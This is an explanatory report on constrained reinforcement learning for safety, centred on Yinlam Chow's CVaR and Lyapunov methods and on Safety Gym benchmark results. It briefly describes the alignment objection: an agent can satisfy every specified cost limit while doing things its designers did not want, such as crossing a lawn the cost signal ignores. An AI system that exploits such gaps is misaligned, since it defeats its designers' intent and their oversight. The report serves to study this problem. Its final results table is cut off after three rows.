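# Yinlam Chow's constrained-MDP approach to safety and the alignment objection to it

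## What it means to state safety as a limit on cost

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, shifting over time towards the actions that earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning is an approach to AI safety in which the designer rewards the agent for doing its task, adds a separate cost signal for unsafe events, and sets a ceiling on that cost. Yinlam Chow has spent much of his career on how agents can learn under such ceilings, both on the average cost and on the cost of the worst outcomes. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 2017, worked at DeepMind from 2017 to 2019, and is now a research scientist at Google Research, according to his Google Research staff page, *Yinlam Chow*.

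The main objection to the approach is that an agent can stay within every limit its designers specified and still not do what they wanted. Critics direct this objection at constrained reinforcement learning in general, not at Chow by name. Judging it requires knowing exactly what the limits restrict, which the example of a robot with two routes can show.

### The model

Work in this area starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward at each step. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each available action in each state. The return is the total reward over a run, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

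A constrained MDP (CMDP) has a second signal as well, the constraint cost $c$, and a threshold $d$, the largest total constraint cost the designer allows. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

The goal is to maximize average total reward while keeping average total cost at or below $d$. A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs is the usual reference for the theory. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Joshua Achiam and colleagues, 2017) uses this formulation and allows several costs, each with its own threshold. *CSPO* (2026), a recent algorithm paper, uses essentially the same one. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018)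 minimizes a task cost instead of maximizing a reward, which changes only a sign. It calls a policy "safe" if the policy satisfies the cumulative cost constraints, and the word means nothing more in the mathematics.

The robot comes to a fork and must choose between a shortcut and a detour. The shortcut earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 4, one unit for each step on unsafe ground. The detour earns 6 and has a cost of 0. The cost threshold is 1, and there is no discounting.

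If the robot takes the shortcut with probability $p$, its average return is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$ and its average cost is $4p$. The limit $4p \le 1$ gives $p \le 0.25$. So the best policy takes the shortcut 25% of the time and earns 7 on average.

An ordinary MDP always has a best policy that is deterministic, meaning that it makes the same choice every time it is in the same state, but in a CMDP every best policy may need randomness. A robot limited to a deterministic policy would have to take the detour and settle for 6. Csaba Szepesvári works through a similar two-state case in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). He grants that randomness is hard to justify in practice, since people want to know why a machine acted differently on different days. But ruling it out makes the problem computationally harder. Even checking whether any deterministic policy meets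 the limits is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

The best policy in a CMDP also depends on where runs begin. Suppose half of the robot's runs start beyond the fork, where there are no hazards. Those runs lower the average cost, so the limit now allows the robot to take the shortcut in half of the runs that reach the fork, even though the shortcut is as dangerous as before. Because the limit applies to the average, harmless runs in one place allow more harmful runs in another.

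### Why not just subtract a penalty?

If the robot instead maximizes a single signal, reward minus a weighted penalty for cost, no fixed weight singles out the right policy. With penalty weight $w$, the shortcut is worth $10 - 4w$ and the detour is worth 6. For any weight below 1, the robot always takes the shortcut, at an average cost of 4. For any weight above 1, it always takes the detour. At exactly 1, both routes are worth 6, so every mixture of them ties, including the 25% mixture and always taking the shortcut.

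Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same pattern in a monitoring task. Their agent moves among three regions and must spend at least a third of its time in each of the first two and as much time as possible in the third. If both weights are below 1, the agent neglects the requirements. If the larger weight is above 1, it stays in one region permanently. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies are equally good.

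Outside reinforcement learning the failure can be worse. In *Position*, a paper against fixed penalties in deep learning, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give the example of minimizing $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer again switches at a penalty weight of 1. Below that weight it is $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and above it $x = 0$, which is more cautious than the limit requires. The penalized curve bulges upward in the middle, so its lowest points are always at the ends. Even at a weight of exactly 1, only the two endpoints tie, and the correct answer, $\arcsin \epsilon$, is not a minimum. The robot's penalized return is a straight line in $p$ that goes flat at a weight of 1, so there the right mixture at least ties with the others.

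For the robot, this may not matter much. A weight of 1.01 keeps it on the detour every time, which is safe and gives up one point of return. But someone has to know that the weight must exceed 1, and that number changes with the rewards. If the shortcut's reward rises from 10 to 14, the tie moves to a weight of 2, and a weight of 1.5 that used to keep the robot off the hazards now sends it over them on every run. The constraint's threshold of 1 still means what it did before, and the best feasible policy still takes the shortcut a quarter of the time. Ramirez and colleagues argue more generally that a penalty weight sets an exchange rate between two quantities and has no meaning on its own, whereas a threshold is in the units of the thing it limits. In a task that required a neural network to drop half of its parameters, finding a good enough weight took seven full training runs. They exempt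 soft preferences from their argument, since an exchange rate may be what the designer wants there.

### Letting the penalty weight move

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty and adjusts its weight during training. It works on the quantity

$$L(p,w) = (6 + 4p) - w\,(4p - 1),$$

the return minus the weight times the excess of cost over the threshold. For a given $w$, the robot can get $10 - 3w$ by always taking the shortcut or $6 + w$ by always taking the detour. The larger of these two numbers is smallest at $w = 1$, where both equal 7. That is exactly the return of the best feasible policy, and the agreement is no accident: Calvo-Fullana and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that it holds for constrained problems of this kind generally. So the right weight reveals how much the best policy earns without revealing which policy it is. Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors.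 Against an opponent who plays uniformly at random, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only uniform play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

In practice, the algorithm starts with a low weight and adjusts it after each batch of runs. It raises the weight if the batch's cost was above the threshold and lowers it if the cost was below, in proportion to the difference. Each shortcut run exceeds the robot's threshold by 3 and each detour run falls short of it by 1, so a shortcut raises the weight three times as much as a detour lowers it. Over many runs, the weight can stay near 1 only if the robot takes three detours for every shortcut, which is the 25% mixture.

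At nearly every moment, however, the robot's current policy is either "always shortcut" or "always detour", and only the average over time is correct. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that the actions taken during this process meet the constraints in the long run with probability one and come within a small margin of the best return. They also proved that one cannot, in general, stop the process and keep the last policy. They therefore keep updating the weight after deployment and give the policy the current weight as part of the state.

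### Limits on the bad runs

The 25% mixture meets its limit even though one run in four has a cost four times the threshold. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the cost stands for. The average is the right measure for scuffed paint, because the owner pays the repair bills over many runs, but few people would accept it for injuries. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) studied two limits that apply directly to bad runs.

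A chance constraint limits the probability that total cost exceeds a given amount. Suppose at most 10% of the robot's runs may have a cost above 1. Every shortcut run costs more than 1 and no detour run does, so the robot may take the shortcut in 10% of runs, for an average return of 6.4. Chow and his co-authors leave discounting out of their chance-constrained problem because, they argue, a future threat in engineering often matters as much as a present one.

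The weakness of a chance constraint is that it counts bad runs without measuring them. If the shortcut cost 400 instead of 4, the robot could still take it 10% of the time. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure that Chow and his co-authors took over from finance, is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. For a total cost $Z$ and a worst fraction $q$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(Z) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

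The minimizing $\nu$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond that point. Under the 25% mixture, the worst 10% of runs are all shortcut runs, so the CVaR is 4 even though the average cost is 1. The CVaR falls only when $p$ is below 10%. The worst tenth then contains all the shortcut runs and some detour runs, and its average cost is $4p/0.1$, or $40p$. Limiting the CVaR to 1 gives $p = 0.025$, so the robot takes the shortcut in 2.5% of runs and earns 6.1 on average.

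| Limit on the robot | Largest share of shortcut runs | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10 |
| Average cost at most 1 | 25% | 7 |
| Cost above 1 in at most 10% of runs | 10% | 6.4 |
| CVaR over the worst 10% at most 1 | 2.5% | 6.1 |
| Cost never above 1 | 0% | 6 |

CVaR also links the second row of the table to the last. When the worst fraction is 100%, CVaR equals the average cost, and as the fraction shrinks towards zero, it approaches the highest possible cost. In between, the permitted share of shortcuts in this example is a quarter of the worst fraction the designer picks.

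Chow and his co-authors define the CVaR level in two ways. In the percentile-risk paper, the formula divides by $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is a confidence level and the worst 10% corresponds to $\alpha = 0.9$. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) divides by $\alpha$, so the worst 10% corresponds to $\alpha = 0.1$. This report uses the second convention, in which the level is the worst fraction itself.

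Safety limits can be written in many other ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations, including limits that must hold at every step. It lists the limit on expected total cost among the most popular and attributes this to convenience, since cost adds up over a run just as reward does and the same mathematics handles both.

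An average limit can also stand in for a chance constraint, because the probability of ever stepping on unsafe ground is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. To keep that probability at or below 10%, a designer can limit the expected number to 0.1. This limit is more cautious than the chance constraint, since it would let the robot take the shortcut in only 2.5% of runs, while the chance constraint permits 10%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that the two limits are not equivalent, and gives a general formulation that includes Chow's percentile limits as a special case.

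### Where the cost comes from

Every figure in the table follows from a few inputs, including the shortcut's cost of 4. A designer, not the robot, decided that unsafe ground is bad and that one step on it should count as one unit. A person also chooses the threshold, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines the alignment problem as the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. It adds that whether a policy solves this problem depends on the user's intentions as well as the environment. In a CMDP, by contrast, anyone who has the transition probabilities, the cost signal and the threshold can work out whether a policy is feasible without asking the user. If the robot's owner also minds tracks across the lawn, but the cost signal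 doesn't cover lawns, a detour over the lawn still has a cost of 0.

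## Chow's position: bound the total cost and its worst cases

Harm often adds up over a run. A robot may be safe enough if it hits one obstacle but not if it hits fifty, and a rule about single steps can only forbid hits or allow them. In their 2018 Lyapunov paper, Chow and colleagues therefore define safety over the trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions in a run. They also want the agent to stay within its safety limit while it learns, because a robot can wreck its hardware in training as easily as in use. Chow's earlier papers also address rare, severe losses, which an average obscures.

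No single method of Chow's does all of this. His tail-risk methods aim to limit the cost of the finished policy's worst runs, but they guarantee nothing about the policies the agent tries during training. His Lyapunov methods enforce a limit during training, but only on the average cost across runs.

### Tail risk and wrong models

The usual reason to care about CVaR, the average cost over a worst fraction of runs, is bad luck. In their 2015 CVaR paper, Chow and colleagues proved that it also covers a wrong model of the environment. Suppose an adversary may multiply the probability of each transition by some factor $\delta_t$, as long as the factors along any one run multiply to at most a budget $\eta$. Then, for a total cost $Z$,

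$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(Z)=\max_{\delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta}[Z].$$

The average cost over the worst $1/\eta$ of runs equals the expected cost under the worst model that the adversary can produce. Suppose gusts of wind push a robot onto unsafe ground in 2.5% of runs, at a cost of 4, and all other runs cost nothing. The worst tenth of runs then has an average cost of 1. An adversary with a budget of 10 can make the gusts ten times as likely, so they strike in 25% of runs and the expected cost is again 1.

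Because the factors multiply, an adversary who makes one bad step five times more likely has only a factor of two left for the rest of that run. Many older robust methods instead allow the worst case at every step, which makes the agent very cautious. The theorem offers no protection against a hazard to which the model assigns zero probability, because multiplying zero by ten still gives zero.

Chow and his co-authors tested the idea on a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move cost 1, hitting an obstacle cost 40 and ended the run, and noise sent 5% of moves to a random neighboring cell. They trained one policy to minimize average cost and another to minimize CVaR over the worst 11% of runs. Then they shifted each obstacle by one cell with probability one half and ran both policies 400 times on the altered maps. The average-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy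 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's cost was about 4% higher.

The theorem does not guarantee this result, since a shifted obstacle can block a cell that the model treated as free. The result is separate evidence that caution about bad luck also helps when the map is wrong. It also concerns CVaR as an objective rather than a limit. The single cost signal counts a collision as equal to 40 moves, which is the kind of fixed trade-off that constraints are meant to replace.

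### An optimality claim that failed

To find the CVaR policy, Chow and his co-authors adapted value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates an estimate of the best achievable cost from each state. Their version keeps an estimate for each pair of a state $x$ and a worst fraction $y$:

$$V(x,y)=\min_a\Big[C(x,a)+\gamma\max_{\xi}\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,\xi(x')\,V\big(x',\,y\,\xi(x')\big)\Big].$$

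$C$ is the cost of the step, and $\xi$ contains the factors, each at most $1/y$, by which the adversary multiplies the probabilities of the next states. If the adversary triples the probability of a next state, the calculation continues from that state with a worst fraction three times as large, because the adversary has used part of its budget. In practice, the algorithm computes $V$ at a few values of $y$ (21 in the grid test) and interpolates between them. The 2015 paper claimed that the method approaches the global optimum as the spacing between these values shrinks, and that it solves the problem for all risk levels at once.

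The optimality claim is false. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision. A run starts in state A or state B with equal probability, and the aim is to maximize the average reward over the worst half of runs. State B always gives a reward of 10. In state A, the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. If it takes the sure 0, the worst half of runs is the half that starts in A, which averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half consists of −50s and 10s and averages −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but value iteration returns 4.

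The recursion is wrong because it lets the agent pick its action after the adversary has set the weights. A real agent commits to a policy first, and the adversary then picks the weights that hurt that policy most. In the recursion, if the adversary puts all its weight on A, the agent gambles, and if it puts 40% on A, the agent takes the sure 0. The adversary does best with 60%, which gives the value of 4 that no actual policy can achieve. At that weight the gamble and the sure 0 tie, so a policy taken from the calculation may well gamble and end up with −14.

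Spacing the risk levels more finely doesn't help. Hau and his co-authors state that their example contradicts two theorems of the 2015 paper, and that the mistake had spread to several later papers and to work on motion planning for automated vehicles. They thank Chow for comments that inspired their paper's topic and results, and one of them, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, regularly writes with him.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, showed that the value the recursion assigns to a policy is never worse than the policy's true CVaR and can be better, so a policy can look safer than it is. They also built an MDP in which no single policy of this type is best at every starting risk level. Another algorithm based on the same recursion therefore could not provide one solution for all levels, and they advise training a policy for each level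 that matters.

Most of the rest of the 2015 paper still holds. Its theorem about wrong models concerns a fixed policy, and the underlying decomposition is correct for a fixed policy, as Hau and colleagues proved again more simply. The failure counts on the altered maps are also still valid, because they came from running the policies. But we can no longer be sure that the CVaR policy was the best one available.

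### Tail risk as a limit

Hau and his co-authors also say that their result leaves Chow's percentile-risk paper untouched, because its method keeps track of accumulated cost instead of a changing risk level. That paper, which appeared in 2015 and in a journal in 2018, extends *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014), by Chow and Ghavamzadeh. In it, Chow and colleagues keep the task cost $G$ apart from the constraint cost $Z$ and minimize the average of $G$ while holding the CVaR of $Z$ at or below a threshold $d$. With policy parameters $\theta$, penalty weight $w$ and worst fraction $q$, the Lagrangian is

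$$L(\nu,\theta,w)=\mathbb{E}[G_\theta]+w\Big(\nu+\tfrac1q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_\theta-\nu,0)\big]-d\Big).$$

After each batch of runs, the algorithm adjusts three quantities:

- The cutoff $\nu$, where the worst fraction begins, rises if more than a fraction $q$ of the runs cost at least $\nu$ and falls if fewer do.
- The policy parameters $\theta$ shift to make runs with a high task cost less likely, with an extra push against runs whose constraint cost exceeds the cutoff.
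- The penalty weight $w$ moves as it did in the example of the two routes, with the estimated CVaR in place of the average cost.

The cutoff moves fastest and the penalty weight slowest, so the proof can treat the slower quantities as fixed while the faster ones settle. Chow and his co-authors proved that the policy converges with probability one, but only to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy would improve it. They also give versions that update during a run and include the constraint cost so far in the state, so an agent can behave more carefully once that cost is high. Their proof for these versions assumes a way of sampling that differs from following the policy, and they left the realistic case, sampling by following the policy, to future work.

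One of their experiments shows how a local optimum can make a policy more cautious than its limit requires. A buyer watches a price that doubles or halves at random and must decide when to accept it, with a limit of 3 on the average cost over the worst 5% of runs. Without the limit, the basic algorithm reached an average cost of 1.18 and a worst-5% average of 4.46. With the limit, both figures were about 2.00, so the policy was well within its limit but its average cost was 70% higher than without it. Chow and his co-authors attribute the unused room to local optimality and suggest mixing the cautious policy with the unconstrained one to use it up. The version that updates during runs did better, with an average of 1.34 and a worst-5% average of 2.21.

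Their other experiment was about advertising. An Adobe simulator, trained on data from a Fortune 50 company's website, let the agent choose among four classes of ad over 15 steps and counted the clicks. The limit required an average of at least 0.12 discounted clicks in the worst 5% of cases. Adding the limit to the basic algorithm raised the reported worst-case average from 0.037 to 0.126 and lowered mean clicks from 0.396 to 0.287. For the version that updates during runs, the worst-case average rose from 0 to 0.137, while the mean fell by more than half, from 0.581 to 0.253.

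However, these worst-case figures can't be averages over the worst 5% of users. Even at the last step, a click counts for about 0.75 after discounting, so a mean of 0.287 implies that more than 60% of users never clicked, and the worst 5% must average zero. The figures do fit an average over everyone except the top 5%. If that is what the experiment measured, the limit spread clicks more evenly among ordinary users. An advertiser may want that, but the experiment is then a poor test of protection against rare disasters, and the buyer's problem is better evidence of it.

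### When an agent learns only from its worst runs

Chow returned to tail risk with Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*. The standard way to improve CVaR is to collect a batch of runs, keep the worst few percent and adjust the policy using only those. This wastes most of the data and can discard the runs that contain the solution.

Their example is a maze with a short path past a guard post and a long path around it. In 20% of runs a guard is present on the short path and takes an average of 32 points, while reaching the goal earns 16. The long path has the better CVaR, although the short path scores higher on average. But early in training, the worst 5% of runs all met the guard or never reached the goal. A run that succeeds by the long path is never among them, so the algorithm never learns from it. Greenberg and his co-authors call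 this "blindness to success".

The algorithm can stop learning completely. At one point in the maze experiment, 90% of runs reached neither the guard nor the goal and had the same low return. Because the worst 5% all had the same return, no small change to the policy affected the CVaR, and the algorithm had no direction to move in. They proved that escape is very unlikely. If a quarter of runs tie for worst, the target is the worst 5%, and each batch has 400 runs, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

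Their remedy starts training with all runs counted equally and gradually narrows to the worst fraction of them. Meanwhile, a separate sampler picks harder conditions, such as a higher chance of a guard, so that the agent still encounters danger often. In maze, driving and resource-allocation tests, the combined method beat the standard one on CVaR and average return. The percentile-risk algorithm should be less prone to this blindness because its policy update includes the task cost of every run, not only the bad ones.

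The remedy is risky outside a simulator, because the agent begins by ignoring risk and the sampler deliberately puts it in dangerous conditions.

### Staying within the limit while learning

The percentile-risk method has a similar gap, as Chow acknowledges. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), Chow, Nachum and colleagues cite it as an example of the Lagrangian approach and call the lack of any guarantee during training a major drawback.

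The 2018 Lyapunov paper replaces the moving penalty with a check in every state. The method starts from a feasible policy, the baseline. Suppose the threshold is 5, the baseline's expected constraint cost is 3 and its runs last 20 steps. The unused 2 units, spread evenly over the run, leave a slack of

$$\epsilon=\frac{5-3}{20}=0.1\ \text{per step}.$$

The Lyapunov function $L(x)$ is the constraint cost that the baseline would still incur from state $x$, plus 0.1 for each step still to come. At the start it is 3 + 2 = 5, exactly the threshold. A new policy $\pi$ passes the check in state $x$ if

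$$c(x)+\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,a)\,L(x')\ \le\ L(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the constraint cost of the current step. If this holds in every state, then $L$ falls on average at each step by at least the cost just incurred. The expected total therefore cannot exceed the starting value of 5.

Suppose that, halfway through a run, the baseline's expected cost over the remaining 10 steps is 1.2, so $L$ is 2.2. The baseline's usual action leads to states where $L$ averages 2.1, and a faster, riskier action leads to states where it averages 2.5. The current step adds no cost, so the average after the step cannot exceed 2.2, and the agent may take the riskier action up to 25% of the time. The agent needs only the values of $L$ to work this out.

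The best policy that passes every check becomes the new baseline, and the algorithm recomputes the slack. Chow and colleagues proved that if the first baseline is feasible, every later policy is too, so the agent never has to break the limit to learn.

This protection depends on starting from a feasible baseline. When the environment is unknown, somebody has to find that baseline first, and the search for it is unprotected. In the paper's learning experiments, the agents began with a randomized policy, and the reported result is that they stayed safe once they had found a safe policy.

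The theorem on optimality has a much stricter condition. It guarantees that the best policy passes the checks only if the baseline is already close to that policy. In the example above, if no step costs more than 1, the action probabilities of the two policies may differ by at most 0.25 percentage points in any state. Chow and his co-authors note that this condition is hard to verify because it requires estimating the distance to an unknown optimum. They also say that their practical algorithms have no optimality guarantee, although in tests these often came close to the best policy.

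In the tests, an agent had to cross a grid of 25 by 25 cells and reach a goal quickly while passing over obstacles at most five times on average. Results were averaged over 20 trials. When the agent was given the map, one Lyapunov algorithm stayed within the limit and performed well at every obstacle density. Another also stayed within the limit but performed worse as the number of obstacles grew. The Lagrangian method came close to the best return in most settings but began to exceed the limit on crowded maps. Older methods that use stricter substitute limits always stayed within the original limit but hardly improved on the cautious policy they started from.

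When the agents had to learn without a map, using neural networks, the Lyapunov versions again stayed within the limit once they had found a safe policy. The Lagrangian versions were more likely to exceed it during training and often earned less reward.

### From grids to a real robot

A robot's speed and steering can take any value, unlike the four moves available in each cell of a grid, and there are infinitely many states to check. The 2019 paper deals with this in two ways.

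Parameter projection adjusts the policy network's weights so that the update meets the Lyapunov condition. In practice it enforces the condition only on average over sampled states, which loses some of the state-by-state protection. With a common choice of slack, the resulting constraint matches the one in constrained policy optimization (CPO).

Action projection lets the network propose any action, then adds a final layer that changes the action just enough to pass an approximate check in the current state. Chow and his co-authors expected this to be less conservative, and in many of their tests it learned faster and broke the limit less. They compared it with their own variant of CPO, which omits one of the original's safeguards, a search that shortens each update when necessary.

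The simulated tasks included a running robot with a speed limit and agents that collected objects while avoiding bombs. The Lyapunov methods soon brought the constraint cost below the threshold, while the Lagrangian method's cost hovered around it. The Lyapunov methods rely on learned estimates of future cost, so their guarantee during training holds only if the errors in those estimates are small.

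In a simulated navigation task, a robot had to reach a goal 5 to 10 meters away while keeping its constraint cost within a threshold of 100. The cost measured the energy of its collisions, so the robot could brush a wall but not ram one. Every method settled above the threshold, including both Lyapunov methods, so none of these policies was safe by the 2018 paper's definition. Chow and colleagues attribute the violations to approximation error, randomness in the task and a threshold that was too strict. They add that meeting a constraint in real problems is harder than maximizing return and usually takes much more data. The Lyapunov methods still reached the goal within the collision limit more often than the others, and they kept collision costs lower in a larger building they had not trained in.

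Chow and his co-authors then ran the action-projection policy on a real Fetch robot in an office. The robot drove 500 meters over five rounds of 12 trips, through narrow corridors and past people walking by, and avoided the furniture and the people. It wobbled more than it had in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. Several times it found no clear path and stayed where it was instead of squeezing past an obstacle, which they describe as exactly the behavior they wanted.

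## The case for constraints as a standard, and what benchmarks found

Chow and his co-authors tested their methods on tasks and thresholds they picked themselves. Other researchers did the same, so it was hard to tell whose method was safer. To fix this, Ray and two colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2019 that the field should adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its standard way to state the problem of safe exploration, which is learning by trial and error without unacceptable mistakes. They also released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing algorithms.

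### Why separate safety from reward?

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" argues that designers should specify safety separately from the task, and that constraints are a natural way to express safety requirements. It draws this view from engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from the hazards that lead to harm. The paper doesn't endorse any particular algorithm.

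They give two arguments against a single reward with a fixed penalty for unsafe behavior. The first is that a designer who knows how much safety she wants can't work out the right penalty before training. If it is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The robot at the fork had this problem because the penalty weight it needed changed with the shortcut's reward. The second argument is that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't constrain what the agent does while it learns.

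The argument about training is weaker than the one about choosing a penalty. A constraint can require the agent to stay safe during training, but Ray and his co-authors acknowledge that the CMDP framework doesn't explain how an algorithm can achieve this. They add that standard algorithms that discard old experience must keep running into unsafe events to learn about them.

They also point out that most safety requirements have a saturation point, below which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. The threshold marks that point. A fixed penalty has no such threshold, so the agent keeps giving up reward to reduce cost even when this adds no useful safety.

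OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) says constraints let designers pick outcomes instead of trade-offs. The designer of a self-driving car would choose an acceptable collision rate, and training would adjust the penalty for each collision until the car met that rate. OpenAI expected that people would one day measure the safety of AI systems as routinely as their accuracy, and that governments could use these measurements in safety standards.

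Ray and his co-authors claim that cost functions can express a vast range of limits. They base this on the reward hypothesis, the idea that reward functions can describe everything people mean by goals and purposes. The premise is awkward for them because if one reward could describe every goal, nobody would need a separate cost. Szepesvári's essay on constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis helps to show that a single reward is not always enough. It can never make a random mixture of two routes the only best choice, whereas the constraint did so for the robot at the fork.

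### What they take from Chow and what they reject

Ray and his co-authors cite Chow's percentile-risk paper for chance constraints and limits on CVaR, which they treat as extensions of the CMDP. They cite his Lyapunov papers as examples of attempts to stay within limits while exploring, and they also cite the 2019 one as evidence that constrained learning works on complex control problems.

But they reject applying a risk measure to the return from a single fixed reward as an approach to safety, because this mixes up the task with safety. They don't name Chow here, but his 2015 CVaR objective has this form. In his grid test, one signal covered both moves and collisions, so a policy whose worst runs are long detours could have the same CVaR as one whose worst runs end in crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the percentile-risk method, which limits the CVaR of a separate constraint cost.

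Ray and his co-authors also recommend a different measure of safety during training, the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. Chow and his co-authors had compared learning curves by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. The cost rate counts every unsafe step, but Ray and his co-authors concede that it doesn't distinguish steady agents from erratic ones. An agent whose runs alternate between a cost of 0 and a cost of 50 has the same cost rate as one whose runs always have a cost of 25.

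### The Safety Gym results

Safety Gym has three robots: a simple one that slides and turns on a flat surface, a two-wheeled car, and a four-legged walker called Doggo. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals. With two levels of difficulty, that makes 18 constrained environments. Depending on the task, the robot must avoid danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects. The software rearranges the layout before every run, so an agent can't memorize a safe route.

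Each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, whatever the robot touched. Runs last 1,000 steps and the limit on expected total cost is 25, so the robot is allowed an average of one unsafe step in 40. As in any CMDP, only the listed hazards count toward the limit. For example, the easier version of the goal task contains a vase that the robot can hit at no cost.

Ray and his co-authors tested two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), without any information about cost. They then tested a Lagrangian version of each, and CPO, a constrained form of TRPO that calculates a new penalty weight from scratch at every update. They trained each algorithm three times per environment, with different random seeds. These are the averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO scores 1:

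| Algorithm | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

"Violation" is the amount by which cost exceeds the limit, as a fraction of PPO's excess. If the limit is 25 and PPO has an average cost of 125 on some task, a violation of 0.018 means a cost of about 27, and a violation of 0.593 means a cost of about 84.

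Under the ranking rule that Ray and his co-authors use, an agent that breaks the limit ranks below every agent that meets it, regardless of reward. The Lagrangian methods came close to the limit, while CPO did not. On average, the Lagrangian methods' return was two thirds to three quarters lower than PPO's, but the gap varied widely between robots. With the simplest robot, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 57% of PPO's return. With Doggo, it earned 5% and PPO-Lagrangian earned none, so the Doggo agents were safe mostly because they had not learned to do the task.

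CPO's poor result contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced the method. Joshua Achiam, the lead author of that paper, also co-wrote the Safety Gym paper, in which he and his co-authors blame approximation errors for the result and infer that the new tasks are harder than those in earlier tests of CPO. They caution that they tuned each type of algorithm by hand, so the scores don't show the best that each can do.

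### Are Lagrangian methods unstable?

Chow's papers had reported that Lagrangian agents often exceeded the limit during training. In Safety Gym, the Lagrangian approach looked like the reliable one. But Ray and his co-authors compared it with CPO, and did not test either of Chow's Lyapunov methods for continuous control or any limit on tail risk.

The two groups also looked at different things. Chow's complaint was about cost during training, while the violation scores describe the end of training. The cost rate covers training, and the Lagrangian methods beat CPO by a wide margin on that measure too, but it doesn't show the swings that worried Chow. The tasks also differed. Neither group ran CPO exactly as published, and the Safety Gym version also lacked the original's learned predictor of failures.

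CPO's failure suggests that Chow's parameter projection may struggle on hard tasks, because the two methods are closely connected, as Ray and his co-authors also say. It is much weaker evidence about action projection, which corrects each action separately and is the method Chow used on the real robot. Ray and his co-authors note that such corrections can be sensitive to how the designer scales the robot's actions, so even the result of a direct test in Safety Gym would partly depend on that scaling.

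*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym, provided better evidence on stability. It rebuilt the software, added robots, camera-based tasks and tasks for several agents, and released code for 16 algorithms. Its results don't include any of Chow's algorithms. PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training than CPO did with costs far above the limit, and also more with costs far below it. This supports Chow's claim that Lagrangian training is unstable. It is also compatible with the good Lagrangian scores in Safety Gym, because wide swings can still average out to a low cost.

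The ordinary Lagrangian method changes the penalty weight by adding up past violations, so it reacts late and overshoots. Ji and his co-authors also tested a version that uses a PID controller, a standard engineering device, to respond to the current violation and how fast it is changing as well as to past violations. With it, the agent spent less of its training far above the limit.

Their final scores are kinder to CPO than the 2019 results were. The table shows in how many tasks each algorithm's final policy had an average cost within the limit, which was again 25:

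| Algorithm | Navigation tasks (of 20) | Speed-limit tasks (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian with PID | 9 | 6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 |
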